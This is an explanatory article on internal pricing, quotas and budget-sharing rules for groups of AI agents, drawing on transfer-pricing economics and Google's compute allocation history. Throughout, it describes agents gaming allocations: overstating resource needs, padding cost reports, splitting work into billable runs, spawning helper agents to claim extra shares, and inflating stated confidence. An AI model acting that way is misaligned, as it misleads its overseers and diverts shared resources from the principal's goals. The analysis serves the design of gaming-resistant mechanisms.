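# Internal prices within AI organizations and how subunits game them

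## What internal prices are and why groups of AI agents may need them

An internal price, or transfer price, is what an organization charges one of its parts for something another part supplies. Economists have studied such prices between company divisions since at least the 1950s, and engineers have tried using them to share computers. Researchers now propose them for groups of AI agents, which are programs that use language models to carry out long tasks with little supervision.

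Suppose a company has three agents working on the next version of its speech-recognition software. The coding agent writes changes, the testing agent runs them against recorded speech, and the research agent trains small models to find out which designs are worth building. For the week, they have 1,000 hours on the company's accelerators (specialized chips used to train and run AI models) and four hours of an engineer's time to review their work. Together they ask for 1,800 accelerator hours and eleven hours of review.

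Whoever has to cut these requests lacks the information to do it well. The coding agent has a record of how many attempts this kind of change usually takes. The testing agent has seen which tests fail at random and need repeating. The research agent may have good reason to expect that an experiment a tenth of the size would give the same answer. Most of this information is in working notes that nobody else has read. The company could ask the agents what they need, but if more hours make an agent's results look better, it has a reason to overstate its needs. An outside market doesn't help much either. The company might rent more accelerators next month, but this week the pool is fixed, and nobody outside sells the time of an engineer who knows this code.

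Google had the same difficulty with human teams. *Using a Market Economy to Provision Compute Resources Across Planet-wide Clusters* (Stokely, Winget and colleagues, 2025) describes an experimental market in which the company's engineering teams bid for long-term shares of computing capacity. A team knew which combination of processors, memory and disk it needed and whether it could move its work to another site, but the operator of the machines mostly didn't know these things. Setting every limit by hand also worked worse as the system grew.

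### The terms

The three agents form an *AI organization*, a group of AI agents that divide up tasks and work toward one principal's goals (here the company's). Each is a *subunit*, which is an agent, or a team of agents or people, with its own task, budget and score inside a larger organization. *Headquarters* sets the rules, budgets and scores, and may be a person, a firm's central office or a program that assigns work to agents.

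An *intermediate resource* is something one subunit supplies and another uses in making the final product, such as a test run or a batch of checked data. Accelerator time also counts, since the team that runs the machines is a subunit. An *internal price* is the amount charged to one subunit and credited to another, or to headquarters, for such a resource.

*Credits* are the internal currency in which an organization states prices and budgets. *Token Economics for LLM Agents* (He, Chen and colleagues, 2026) treats tokens, the fragments of text that a model reads and writes, as a medium of exchange and a unit of account as well as an input to production. This fits how model providers bill, but tokens are an awkward currency inside an organization because they differ in usefulness, as He and colleagues concede, and an hour of human review has no natural price in tokens.

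A *quota* is a fixed limit on how much of a resource a subunit may use, even if it would pay for more. The *score* is the measure headquarters uses to judge, pay or train a subunit, or to decide whether to give it more resources. *Gaming* means raising one's own score or allocation in ways that don't improve the organization's result, or that harm it. If the research agent needs 450 hours but asks for 900 and gives a false reason, it is gaming through a *misreport*. A testing agent that splits one test into five billable runs is also gaming, even if every line on its invoice is true.

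AI companies already face the allocation problem among their own staff and have tried more than one solution. In Latent Space's *Why Google failed to make GPT-3*, David Luan, who led Google's language-model work for a year, recalls a "Brain Credit Marketplace" at the research group Google Brain, where researchers spent credits on chips at prices that followed supply and demand. Anyone who wanted to run a giant job had to persuade 19 or 20 colleagues not to run theirs, and Luan largely blames this for Google's failure to build GPT-3 first. This is one participant's recollection, but small, evenly spread budgets do have this weakness. More recently, according to The Next Web's *Google has sold so much TPU capacity*, Google's researchers have been queueing for accelerators, and the computer scientist Oren Etzioni has described an internal market that rations them by managerial seniority.

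Most readers will associate "transfer pricing" with tax. When a multinational's factory in one country sells parts to its sales office in another, the price determines how much profit appears in each country, and tax authorities want it to be close to what unrelated companies would agree on. The same price may also influence how many parts the sales office orders, and the two purposes conflict. *Integrating Managerial and Tax Objectives in Transfer Pricing* (Baldenius, Melumad and Reichelstein, 2003) cites a survey in which 77% of a "best practices" group of large companies kept separate internal and tax prices, against 25% of firms outside the group. Three agents under one owner in one country have no taxable profits to divide, so only the price's effect on their decisions matters.

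### Three jobs for one price

An internal price can guide how agents use a scarce resource. Suppose headquarters charges for accelerator hours and raises the price until requests fit the pool. At 3 credits an hour, the research agent shrinks its experiments and cuts its request from 900 hours to 450, the coding agent cuts its request from 500 to 300, and the testing agent cuts its request from 400 to 250, for a total of 1,000. If each agent's willingness to pay matches the value of the hours to the company, then 3 credits is the *shadow price*, the gain in the organization's total result from one more unit of the scarce resource.

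*The Shadow Price of Reasoning* (2026) uses this idea to divide a token budget among many queries to a language model. The procedure starts with a range of prices, from zero to a level at which no query would get tokens. It tries the middle of the range, calculates how many tokens each query should get at that price, and adds them up. If the total exceeds the budget, the price goes up, and the search continues until the budget is just used. A formula gives each query's benefit from tokens, so there are no reports to falsify. With the three agents, headquarters lacks such a formula and has to rely on what the agents ask for.

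A price can also measure what a subunit contributes. When the coding agent pays the testing agent for test runs, headquarters can subtract the testing agent's costs from its income to get a rough profit. Prices can show where to add capacity, too. *Pricing Congestible Network Resources* (MacKie-Mason and Varian, 1994) derives a rule for resources such as file servers and routers, which slow down as they fill up. Write K for capacity, X for total use and Y = X/K for how full the resource is. One more unit of use raises Y by 1/K and delays everybody slightly, and the shadow price p is the sum of those small losses over all users. Expansion is worthwhile exactly when p × X, the revenue from the congestion charge, exceeds c′(K) × K, where c′(K) is the cost of one more unit of capacity. If the accelerators are always full, X equals K, so the test is whether p exceeds c′(K). If hours trade at 3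 credits and an extra hour costs 2, the company should rent more.

A single price rarely does all of this well. Suppose a test run costs the testing agent 2 credits to produce. For a given change, the first run is worth 10 credits to the coding agent, the second 5, the third 3 and the fourth 1. If the price is 2, equal to the cost of one more run, the coding agent buys three runs. They are worth 18 credits and cost 6 to produce, so the organization gains 12, the most it can get. But all 12 appear in the coding agent's account, and the testing agent shows no profit, even though there would be no gain without it. If the price is 4, the testing agent shows a profit of 4, but the coding agent buys only two runs. It forgoes a third run that was worth more than it cost to produce, and the organization's gain drops to 11.

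Limited capacity makes the problem worse. If the testing agent has equipment for only two runs, a price just above 3 credits will limit demand to two, and headquarters can use the margin over cost to estimate roughly what a third run would add. But that margin also goes to the testing agent, so the shortage raises its score. If headquarters kept the margin instead, the testing agent's profit would return to zero.

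Baldenius and colleagues report two objections from the literature on firms. Accountants object that a supplier paid only its unit cost earns no profit, and economists object that markups distort quantities. According to teaching notes from AUEB, the Athens University of Economics and Business, however, where a perfectly competitive outside market exists, its price suits both decisions and evaluation. Human review of one company's code has no such market. ACCA, a professional body for accountants, teaches its students that no single transfer price is right in a given scenario.

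### In what sense an agent has interests

All of this can happen if something pushes an AI agent's behavior toward a higher score, even if the agent doesn't want anything. This push can arise in several ways.

The prompt is the most direct way to set an internal price. *Rewards for Budget-Aware Multi-Turn Agents That Adapt to Arbitrary Test-Time Constraints* (2026) includes a prompt that gives an agent a token budget and reports after each step how much is left. The agent's own reasoning and code count against the budget, but the task description and the replies from its environment do not. An agent that follows these instructions has a reason to write short code but no reason to avoid calls that return enormous replies, even if somebody else pays for processing them.

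Training changes behavior more slowly and leaves less text to inspect. Training a model on a score strengthens whatever behavior earned that score, whether or not the developer intended it. In *Reliable agent engineering should integrate machine-compatible organizational principles*, Xian, Gabison and colleagues (2025) write that an employee's incentives depend on the contract, which tasks are visible, and the balance of risk and reward, while an agent's depend on the reward function someone specified.

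Selection can have the same effect without any training. If an orchestrating program sends more work to whichever testing agent scores best, after enough rounds most of the testing will be done by agents whose habits suit the score, even if no agent has ever changed its behavior to win. These pressures may also conflict, as when an agent is prompted to be candid about costs but its training rewarded large budgets. Experiments are needed to determine which pressure prevails in a given agent.

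### How agent systems meter resources in 2026

Agent systems in 2026 mostly cap resource use and seldom put a price on it. The immediate reason for the caps is runaway spending. Ye and Tan (2026), in *Agent Contracts*, describe a case from late 2025 in which two agents spent eleven days asking each other for clarification and ran up a $47,000 bill. Khan (2026), in *Token Budgets*, collected 63 confirmed overruns from public bug reports for 21 software frameworks for building agents. Because of that source, the cases show that the problem recurs but don't establish how common it is.

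A hierarchical budget follows the chain of delegation. If the coding agent has 300 hours and starts a helper with 50, the helper's use has to count against both budgets. *Agent libOS* (Zhang, 2026) applies every charge to the acting process and each of its ancestors. *Concordat* (2026) deducts the 50 hours from the parent's allowance when the parent delegates them, so that nobody can spend them twice. An early version accepted negative amounts, so a parent could increase its own allowance by delegating a negative number of hours. The next version fixed this.

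Timing is harder to handle, because the number of tokens a model call uses is known only when the call ends. Zhang's system therefore reserves the maximum a call could use, then charges the observed amount when the call ends. If a crash leaves the outcome unclear and no better measurement exists, it charges the maximum. Without reservations, several helpers working in parallel can each look up the same remaining balance and each spend it. Khan found this fault in 11 of the catalogued cases and reproduced it. The careless version overspent in all 30 runs, and three more disciplined versions never did. However, the default method in Khan's software reserves four to six times what calls actually use, and other agents cannot use that money while a call runs.

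An agent contract makes such a budget part of a wider agreement. Ye and Tan define a contract by seven parts: inputs, outputs, permitted skills, resource limits, time limits, success criteria and termination conditions. An orchestrator can issue subcontracts as long as their combined budgets don't exceed its own. It holds back a reserve, typically 10–15%, and divides the rest equally, by estimated difficulty, or according to what the agents request, with caps "to prevent over-claiming". Any unspent budget returns to a common pool. A monitor outside the agent stops it once it exceeds a limit, but can do so only between calls.

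In one test, a coding agent and a reviewing agent worked through 70 programming problems with and without a contract. With the contract, average use fell from 34,606 tokens to 3,461. The contract also halved the permitted rounds of revision, so the token budget was not the only cause of the drop. The success rate fell from 60.0% to 52.9%. This difference was not statistically significant, but a test of only 70 problems could miss a real loss of that size. In a second test, on 50 research topics, the subcontracts never added up to more than the parent budget, but one agent with a limit of 40,000 tokens had used 56,000 by the time the monitor stopped it.

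These controls limit spending, but headquarters can't use them to judge whether the next accelerator hour would do more good in testing or in research. They handle human review even less well. *Concordat* lets an agent request certain steps that only an approver can authorize, but its budgets cover tokens, tool calls and dollars, not the approver's time. Actual prices between agents are still only a research design. In *Decentralized LLM Workflows via Sequential Auctions* (2026), agents trade a task step by step. Each agent pays for its own model calls and receives the proceeds of the next auction, and the agent that finishes the task collects the final reward.

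### Evidence from people

Most of the evidence on gaming internal prices comes from people: managers of business units and users of shared computers. Whether it applies to AI agents has to be argued case by case. Xian and colleagues favor borrowing from organization science but still hold that a system of language-model agents differs fundamentally from a human organization. A manager has a career, a reputation and perhaps a conscience. Many agents exist for one task and then disappear, which is why Ye and Tan don't rely on punishing them and instead hold the orchestrator that set the budgets responsible. Headquarters can also do things with an agent that it could never do with a manager, such as rerunning the same agent on the same task at a different price.

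Findings about human organizations carry over best to AI agents when they follow from the arithmetic of the allocation rule. If headquarters divides 1,000 hours in proportion to requests, a subunit gets more by asking for more, whether it is a person, a language model or a ten-line script. How often people resist inflating their requests depends on shame, habit and the fear of getting caught, so we can't use a rate measured in managers to estimate the rate for agents.

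## Choosing between prices, quotas and central allocation

Because proportional division rewards inflated requests, headquarters needs another rule for the 1,000 accelerator hours. It could charge a price and let the agents decide how much to buy, or give each agent a quota. It could adopt a *strategyproof* sharing rule, under which no agent can gain by misreporting, whatever the others do. It could estimate what each agent would achieve with more hours and compute the split itself. Or it could drop internal accounts, give all three agents the same objective and let them divide the hours among themselves.

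Agent systems usually allocate work centrally. *MarketBench* (2026), a test of AI agents as bidders, describes both research systems and commercial coding agents as hierarchies in which one controller divides the work, assigns it and deals with failures. In 1945 the economist Friedrich Hayek made the classic argument for prices, that they bring together local knowledge. *Error-Aware Reverse Auction Mechanism for Large Language Model Routing* (2026) applies this argument to picking a language model for each query. Model providers have more inside knowledge of their models than a central router has, so they predict how well their models will perform and bid. In experiments this gave a better trade-off between cost and performance than central routing.

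*Decentralized LLM Workflows via Sequential Auctions* makes a stronger case for markets. In a simulated research service, agents that used a small model and traded tasks with one another succeeded 73.4% of the time. A single agent succeeded 48.4% of the time with the same model and 78.8% with a stronger model that cost about thirty times as much per task. The study compared the market with single agents, so it doesn't show how a market would compare with a central allocator that knew each specialist's record.

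### When a price beats a quota

The standard analysis of this choice is *Prices vs. Quantities* (1974), by the economist Martin Weitzman. It considers a large organization whose center can either order an amount of some good or set a transfer price and let the producer choose the amount. The two methods differ because the center has to commit before it knows the producer's costs. If it knew all costs and benefits, they would be equivalent, since every price would lead to a known quantity.

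Suppose headquarters wants about 100 test runs a week. Each further run costs the testing agent 0.1 credits more than the one before. Headquarters' estimate of these costs is 2 credits per run too high or 2 too low, with equal probability. With a quota of 100, the testing agent makes 100 runs whatever its costs. With a price set at the expected cost of the hundredth run, it makes 120 runs when costs turn out low and 80 when they turn out high. If every run is worth the same to the company, the price gains the company an average of 20 credits a week over the quota.

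Usually, though, extra runs are worth less and less, and then swings in quantity do harm. Weitzman's formula for the advantage of a price over a quota is

Δ = σ² × (B″ + C″) / (2 × C″²)

Here σ² is the variance of the error about marginal cost (4 in the example), and C″ is the rate at which marginal cost rises (0.1). B″ is the rate at which marginal benefit changes, which is negative when each extra run is worth less than the last. If the value of a run falls by only 0.02 credits with each run, the price is better by 16 credits. If it falls by 0.5, the quota is better by 80. Whether the price or the quota is better depends only on whether the marginal cost curve or the marginal benefit curve is steeper. More uncertainty about costs makes the difference between them larger. Uncertainty about benefits doesn't affect the comparison, as long as it is unrelated to the uncertainty about costs.

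Weitzman's example of a steep benefit curve is a rescue operation that needs a certain number of flights. Ordering airlines to supply planes would be wasteful, because some could do it much more cheaply than others, but setting a price and getting too few planes would be a disaster. Specialized ball bearings are a less dramatic example. If a factory runs short, machines and half-finished goods stand idle along the line, while surplus bearings only take up storage. Many intermediate resources in an AI organization are probably like the bearings. For example, if a release can't ship without its security tests, a price that produces only 80% of them is of little use.

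Timing can also favor a quota. If test runs are both most expensive and most valuable in the week before a release, a price leads the testing agent to cut back that week. But Weitzman's comparison matters little if the center can revise its instructions continually and producers respond at once. A program that reprices accelerator time every minute comes close to this, at least for short jobs, but it can't recover the hours from a three-week training run that it priced wrongly on the first day.

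Having many producers strengthens the case for prices. When their costs vary independently, a uniform price shifts work toward the producers with the lowest costs that week, and the errors in total output partly cancel. With only a few agents, this advantage shrinks and a single agent can influence the price. An agent that buys 450 of the 1,000 hours can lower the price it pays by asking for somewhat fewer, so its request no longer reveals what the hours are worth to it.

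Setting a price also requires measuring what is being priced. Weitzman's example is pollution seeping from an open-pit mine, which is nearly impossible to measure, although an inspector can easily check whether the mine has installed the right equipment. Human review is also hard to measure, because headquarters can count minutes but a tired reviewer's minutes are worth less. A rule that every change to the payment code gets one review is much easier to enforce than a price.

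### Fixed pools and tradable quotas

The number of accelerator hours this week is fixed, which makes the problem easier. When supply is known and fixed, Weitzman prefers a hybrid of prices and quotas to either alone. People receive ration tickets and can resell them at a market price. Headquarters could give each of the three agents 333 hours and let them trade. The total can't exceed the pool, and the hours move toward whoever will give up the most for them.

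How much an agent will bid depends on its budget as well as its need. Weitzman (1977), in *Is the Price System or Rationing More Effective*, finds that prices are better at getting a scarce good to those who need it most when needs differ widely and incomes are fairly equal. Rationing does better when needs are similar or incomes are unequal. In an AI organization, an agent's income is the credits it gets from headquarters. If the research agent starts with ten times the testing agent's credits, a high bid from it is weak evidence of need.

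Trading can also do harm when the organization needs several things together. *Prices vs. Quantities vs. Tradable Quantities* shows that fixed quotas may beat tradable ones when the regulated goods are not perfect substitutes. When the goods are complements, tradable quotas are never the best of the three instruments. If a release needs both new code and tests of that code, a coding agent that buys up the testing agent's hours may leave the company with more code than it can test.

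Prices also don't reflect spillovers. If one experiment by the research agent would save the other two agents weeks of work, but only the research agent pays for it, the research agent will buy too few hours. Headquarters could subsidize the experiment, but to set the subsidy it would need to know what the experiment is worth to everyone, and if it knew that, it could just as well assign the hours directly.

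### Sharing rules that leave nothing to gain from lying

A cap can ensure that recipients lose nothing by reporting their needs honestly, without any payments. *Incentive Compatible Mechanisms for Sequential Fair Resource Allocation with Private Demands* (Salamat, Sinclair and Iravani, 2026) studies a planner who visits recipients one by one and must rely on their reports of what they need. Under a cap, each recipient gets what it asks for up to a limit announced in advance. With a cap of 400 hours, a research agent that needs 450 gets 400 whether it asks for 450 or 900. A testing agent that needs 250 gets 250, and asking for more would only burden it with a surplus.

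In simulations, planners who ignored strategic reporting could lose far more than planners who used only rules that induce honest reporting, and the loss was greatest when supplies were neither plentiful nor very scarce. However, the model assumes that a surplus leaves the recipient worse off. If every extra hour improves an agent's score, each agent will ask for 400 hours, and the cap will divide the hours equally regardless of need.

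Dividing several resources at once requires a more elaborate rule. *Dominant Resource Fairness* (Ghodsi, Zaharia and colleagues, 2011) proposed one for computing clusters, where one user's jobs may need mostly memory and another's mostly processors. A user's *dominant resource* is the one where its tasks take up the largest fraction of the cluster's total. The rule equalizes users' shares of their dominant resources and makes those shares as large as possible.

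Users A and B share a cluster with 9 processors (CPUs) and 18 gigabytes (GB) of memory. Each of A's tasks needs 1 CPU and 4 GB, which is 1/9 of the CPUs and 2/9 of the memory, so A's dominant resource is memory. Each of B's tasks needs 3 CPUs and 1 GB, which is 1/3 of the CPUs and 1/18 of the memory, so B's dominant resource is CPUs. If A runs y tasks and B runs z, equal dominant shares require 2y/9 = z/3, or y = 1.5z. Together they use y + 3z = 4.5z CPUs, so all 9 are in use when z = 2 and y = 3. A gets 3 CPUs and 12 GB, and B gets 6 CPUs and 2 GB. Each has two thirds of the cluster's supply of its dominant resource, and 4 GB of memory stay idle.

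A market would use those 4 GB. In conference slides, Ghodsi and colleagues compare their rule with one in which each user starts with half of each resource and trades at competitive prices. A then runs about 4.1 tasks and B about 1.6, with no processor or memory left over. But B can gain in this market by falsely claiming that its tasks need 2 GB each. Its share of the processors rises from 55% to 60%, enough for 1.8 tasks, and A drops to 3.6. Under dominant resource fairness, B would receive 2 GB more memory that it can't use, and would run no extra tasks.

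This protection can reduce total benefit. Parkes, Procaccia and Shah (2015) show in *Beyond Dominant Resource Fairness* that with m resources the rule can deliver as little as roughly 1/m of the greatest possible total. They also prove that no strategyproof rule avoids this weakness in their setting. The proofs assume that users need resources in fixed proportions and can run fractions of a task. If tasks are indivisible, no strategyproof rule can both avoid waste and guarantee every user at least what an equal split would give it.

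AI agents can also exploit the rule by registering helpers as separate users, because it takes the list of users as given. If B registers a helper with the same needs, three users share the cluster, and each gets 40% of its dominant resource. B and its helper together now hold 80% of the processors and run 2.4 tasks instead of 2, while A falls from 3 to 1.8. Headquarters can prevent this by counting helpers as part of the agent that started them, as hierarchical budgets already do. A more basic limitation is that the rule doesn't account for what a task is worth to the company. Headquarters can give users different weights, but it needs another way to determine them.

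### Letting headquarters compute the split

Where headquarters can estimate the value of spending, it may not need the agents' requests at all. Hamri and Talgam-Cohen (2026), in *ZEBRA*, divide a money budget among the phases of a coding job: planning, breaking the problem into parts, writing the code and refining it. Before work starts, an allocating agent estimates how many tokens each phase needs to reach about 50% of its potential quality and how many to reach about 90%. It also estimates a ceiling a, the most the phase can contribute. From these numbers the system fits a curve for each phase,

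f(x) = a × (1 − e^(−bx))

where x is the money spent on the phase and b measures how quickly further spending stops helping. An ordinary algorithm then finds the shadow price λ by the same kind of search as in *The Shadow Price of Reasoning*, and each phase gets money until another dollar would add only λ to quality. A phase whose first dollar would add less than λ gets nothing. A second version multiplies the phases' qualities instead of adding them, to reflect that one bad phase can spoil the whole job.

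The main test compared ZEBRA with a language model that split the budget directly, using 150 programming problems and 15 runs per problem and setting. With half the money an unrestricted run would spend, the multiplying version of ZEBRA kept 94.4% of the unrestricted quality, against 88.1% for the direct split. With 80% of the money, the adding version kept 98.1%, against 94.3%. Almost all the gain came from medium and hard problems. The direct split put about half the budget into refinement regardless of the problem, while ZEBRA put more there as problems got harder.

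Most of the benefit seems to come from the algorithm. When Hamri and Talgam-Cohen gave the language model the same curves and asked it to optimize, the score fell by more than four points. *Teaming Up with AI* (Immorlica and Talgam-Cohen, 2026) concludes that agents can predict what a task will need but are less reliable at optimizing from their own predictions. The main ZEBRA test used GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini, both old models by now, but the weakness hasn't disappeared. In *$R^3$-Bench* (2026), six flagship models had to divide a shared budget among several problems. Without tools and under moderate budget pressure, an equal split beat the model's own policy for three of the six.

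Simple rules also did about as well as ZEBRA. On question answering with three phases, ZEBRA kept 92.4% of the unrestricted quality, against 82.9% for the direct split, but an equal split did just as well. On the programming problems, a fixed split based on what each phase normally uses tied with one version of ZEBRA and came close to the other. Making ZEBRA's estimates also used about a third as much as the tighter budget, in addition to the budget itself. When the question-answering test counted this against that budget, ZEBRA's advantage over the direct split was no longer statistically significant. A company that runs the same kind of job every day may therefore do better to measure its phases once and fix the shares.

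In ZEBRA the phases have no accounts or scores, and none of them supplies its own curve. If they supplied their own curves, a phase could get more money by exaggerating. Suppose two phases share $2 and have identical curves, with a ceiling of a = 0.5 and with b = 1. If both report honestly, each gets $1. If one claims a ceiling of 1, it gets $1.35 and the other gets $0.65, and total quality falls by about 3.5%. If both claim a ceiling of 1, each gets $1 again, but the computed shadow price is twice the true one, so headquarters may expand the budget unnecessarily.

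Hamri and Talgam-Cohen found that performance held up well when they added random errors to the curves, but large correlated errors eliminated the advantage over the direct split. They didn't test the errors that would arise if each phase skewed its own curve to get more money. *Strategic Calibration in LLM Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) gives some reason to expect such errors. The experimenters kept an agent's answer, evidence and initial confidence fixed and changed only the reward for its report. Agents inflated their stated confidence when it affected which agent was selected, and a reward designed to encourage accuracy reduced the inflation but didn't end it. A safer design would estimate the curves from past runs or have an agent that gains nothing from the split estimate them.

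### One objective and no accounts

Headquarters could instead try to remove the motive for exaggerating. Immorlica and Talgam-Cohen point out that developers can program or train an AI agent's objective, which no employer can do with a worker. If the three agents' only objective were the quality of the speech-recognition software, they would have no reason to overstate their needs. This may be the best arrangement for a small team whose members can read each other's notes, and it avoids the work of keeping accounts. But Immorlica and Talgam-Cohen warn that how an agent responds to incentives depends on its training, so stating the common goal in the prompt may not be enough.

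Even perfectly loyal units would lack information they need. Weitzman notes that telling every unit the organization's overall benefit function wouldn't help, because the benefit depends on what all the units do and each controls only its own output. A loyal testing agent deciding whether to use another 50 hours has to know what the research agent would do with them. The shadow price would express the value of that alternative use in a single number. Headquarters could therefore publish the price purely as information and leave it out of every unit's score.

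### How Google's practice changed

Google has used several of these methods. In *Google's own AI researchers jockey for access to its computing*, a May 2026 Bloomberg story carried by The Star, former Google researcher Anna Goldie recalls that colleagues at Google Brain pooled their chip credits and used those of teammates who were asleep or on vacation. This got around the individual budgets, but it isn't clearly gaming, because the teammates were part of the arrangement and the credits would otherwise have sat idle.

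Google's general computing clusters combined quotas with prices. *Large-scale cluster management at Google with Borg* (Verma, Pedrosa and colleagues, 2015) describes a system in which teams bought quota, typically for months at a time, and paid more for higher-priority quota. Many teams bought more than they needed to guard against future shortages. Google responded by overselling low-priority quota so that other jobs could use what the buyers left idle. Verma and colleagues add that quota reduced the need for rules such as dominant resource fairness.

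*Our approach to carbon-aware data centers* (Arshi and Miller, 2025) describes the company's "central fleet" program. Teams now order quota for an amount of processing power or storage instead of ordering their own machines, and the central fleet meets the order from existing stock or buys in bulk. The company estimates that in 2024 the program avoided equipment with embodied emissions of about 260,000 metric tons of carbon dioxide equivalent, but no third party has verified this figure.

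Leadership priorities now determine who gets chips for AI research. The Star reports that Google still has a pool for individual researchers, but it shrinks when the company is training large models. In 2024, one large training run halted some research projects for about three months, and some people abandoned their work. Andrew Dai, another former Google researcher, says that people who want more computing power often choose short-term questions whose answers might go into the next version of Gemini, Google's main AI model. Researchers still compete for chips now that the credits are gone, but they do so by choosing projects that leadership will like.

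None of these accounts gives gaming of the internal market as the reason for the change. Arshi and Miller cite efficiency and carbon. The Star describes a merger of Google Brain with the more top-down DeepMind in 2023 and a race to build large language models. David Luan told Latent Space that Google should have concentrated its resources, with half of its AI chips going to Noam Shazeer, a researcher who wanted to build a very large model. The systems also served different groups, so they don't form a clean before-and-after comparison. The history does fit Weitzman's analysis, because half of a giant training run is worth much less than half as much as the full run.

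Weitzman observed in 1974 that private companies almost never allocate their resources by internal prices alone, and that Ford and General Motors had tried such schemes on a small scale and dropped them. He conceded that this didn't prove prices inferior, since firms may exist precisely to handle the spillovers that prices don't reflect. Google's 2009 auction experiment and its priced quotas show that at least one large company kept finding uses for internal prices.

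| Option | Choose it when | Main risk |
|---|---|---|
| Price | Values differ widely, the agents know things headquarters doesn't, there are many buyers, and use is easy to meter | Too much or too little of something essential |
| Fixed quota | Errors get costly fast, or metering is poor | Hours stay with agents that need them less |
| Tradable quota | The pool is fixed, budgets are similar, and uses can replace one another | Trading starves a complementary task |
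| Strategyproof sharing rule | Requests are hard to check and fairness matters more than total output | Low total value, and gains from splitting into several users |
| Central computation | One project overrides the rest, spillovers are strong, or good data exist on past runs | Biased estimates if the agents supply them |
| Common objective, no accounts | A few agents share information and training has made them reliable | Nobody knows what an hour is worth elsewhere |

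## Setting prices from costs or by negotiation

If headquarters charges for test runs and no competitive outside market sets the price, the company does best to charge the supplier's marginal cost, which is the cost of producing one more unit. Economist Jack Hirshleifer's *On the Economics of Transfer Pricing* (1956) gave the classic analysis, and textbooks repeated his answer for nearly half a century, according to Stanford Graduate School of Business' *Use Weighted Averages to Determine Transfer Pricing*.

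### The marginal cost rule

Let V(q) be the value of q test runs to the coding agent, and C(q) their cost to the testing agent. Credits only move between accounts, so the organization gains V(q) − C(q) whatever the price p. This gain is largest at the quantity q* where one more run would add as much value as cost, or V′(q*) = C′(q*). The coding agent gains V(q) − p × q, so it buys runs until the next one is worth only p. If headquarters sets p = C′(q*), the coding agent buys q* on its own.

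Suppose the testing agent spends 20 credits on each run, plus a fixed 800 credits a week on a test environment, however many runs it makes. The coding agent values q runs a week at 100q − q² credits, so it values the next run at 100 − 2q. At a price of 20, it buys 40 runs. They are worth 2,400 credits and have a variable cost of 800, which leaves a gain of 1,600 before the fixed cost. The testing agent recovers its variable cost but not its fixed cost, so it loses 800 credits a week.

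If marginal cost changes with quantity, headquarters has to set the price at the marginal cost of the best quantity. For example, if the testing agent had to move to slower machines as it got busier, so that marginal cost was 10 + q, the best quantity would be 30 runs and the right price 40. Average variable cost would be only 25, so the testing agent would earn 450 credits above its variable cost. Headquarters needs to know the cost curve and the value curve to find that price. Baldenius (2008), in *Internal Pricing*, considers Hirshleifer's result conceptually important but of limited practical value, because a firm's central office typically can't determine marginal cost product by product.

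Limited capacity raises the right price. Go back to a constant cost of 20 per run, and suppose the testing agent has equipment for only 25 runs. The coding agent would still ask for 40 at a price of 20. To bring demand down to 25, headquarters has to charge 50, which is the 20 credits of variable cost plus a shadow price of 30. In general, with capacity K,

p = C′(K) + λ, where λ = V′(K) − C′(K)

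and λ drops to zero when equipment stands idle.

### The full-cost spiral

A testing agent that loses 800 credits every week looks like a failure, so headquarters may be tempted to include the fixed cost in the price. At 40 runs, the full cost is 20 + 800/40 = 40 credits per run. But at that price the coding agent buys only 30 runs. Spreading the 800 credits over fewer runs raises the full cost to 46.67, and demand falls again. The next prices are 50, 52 and 53.33, and they keep rising in smaller steps toward 60. At 60 credits the coding agent buys 20 runs, and the weekly gain before fixed cost is 1,200 credits, 400 less than at 40 runs, even though testing costs no more than before.

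The spiral stops at 60 only because the fixed cost is 800. At a price p, the testing agent earns (p − 20) × (100 − p)/2 above its variable cost. This peaks at 800, when the price is 60, so no single price could recover more. With a fixed cost of 600, the process would settle at a price of 40 and 30 runs, and the organization would lose only 100 credits. With a fixed cost of 900, the price would climb until the coding agent stopped buying. Thepot (2008) reaches a similar conclusion in a model where the supplier chooses capacity and the buyer chooses output. The supplier in that model passes on all of a low fixed cost but only part of a high one.

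Shared computers had this problem early. *Flexible Pricing of Computer Services* (1968) reports that most university computing centers charged average cost. Prices were therefore high when the machines were idle and low when there was a queue, the reverse of how the shadow price moves. Wyatt (1974), in *Toward Computer Networking*, recounts that Harvard's center raised its prices to make up for unused capacity without cutting its expenses, and by 1971 had accumulated a deficit of $1.6 million. It returned its two main computers to their manufacturers, cut its staff by 40% and bought computing from outside, much of it through a joint center with MIT. Harvard's users could then compare prices. One month's 13,758 jobs, for which they were charged $109,302 under the MIT arrangement, would have cost $51,092 at Princeton's rates, not counting communications costs.

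One advantage of full-cost pricing is that the threat of a spiral can push a supplier to economize. *Full-Cost Transfer Pricing and Cost Management* (2016) uses internal data from a large producer of consumer goods, where full-cost prices could send production units into a "death spiral". The results suggest that the units cut costs to avoid it, concentrating on variable costs and on the products with the best sales prospects. The evidence comes from one company, and its managers presumably had something to lose if their units shrank. A testing agent would have the same reason to economize only if its score fell with its sales and it had some control over its costs.

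### When the supplier reports its own cost

Headquarters could ask the testing agent what a run costs and set the price at that amount. If nobody can check the answer, the testing agent profits most by reporting 60 credits. The coding agent then buys 20 runs for 1,200 credits. The testing agent spends 400 of those on the runs and keeps 800 before fixed cost, while the coding agent's gain falls from 1,600 to 400. The organization again loses 400 credits.

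A cost report that no one can check works like a monopolist's price. *Negotiated versus Cost-Based Transfer Pricing* (Baldenius, Reichelstein and Sahay, 1999) shows that such a report halves the quantity traded when the value of an extra unit falls along a straight line, as it does here. The quantity drops by more than half if that value falls steeply at first and then levels off, and by less than half if it stays high and then falls sharply.

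A price of 60 with 20 runs can therefore mean that the testing agent padded its costs or that a full-cost rule has had nearly its full effect. It can also be the right price, if the agent has equipment for only 20 runs. Headquarters can check for idle equipment to help tell these cases apart, but the check isn't conclusive if the agent decides how much equipment to keep, because the agent could retire machines to justify the price.

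### Negotiation and hold-up

Headquarters could let the two agents bargain instead of relying on anyone's report. If each knows the other's costs and values, they should agree on 40 runs, since any other number would leave them less to share. The price then only determines how they divide the 1,600 credits. An equal split requires a total payment of 1,600 credits, or 40 per run. The full-cost spiral also began at that price, but here the agents settle the quantity and price together, so demand doesn't fall to 30 runs.

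Negotiation can discourage a subunit from spending beforehand to make a trade more valuable. Suppose the testing agent could build a tool that cuts the cost of a run from 20 credits to 10, but only for the coding agent's code. The best quantity would rise to 45 runs and the gain to 2,025 credits, an increase of 425. If the tool costs 300 credits, the company should want it built. But once the tool exists, the agents will bargain over the larger gain, and the testing agent will get half of the increase, or 212.5 credits. That is less than the tool costs, so the testing agent doesn't build it. Economists use the term *hold-up* for this problem, in which a subunit invests too little in things that only its partner can use, because it bears the whole cost and has to share the gain.

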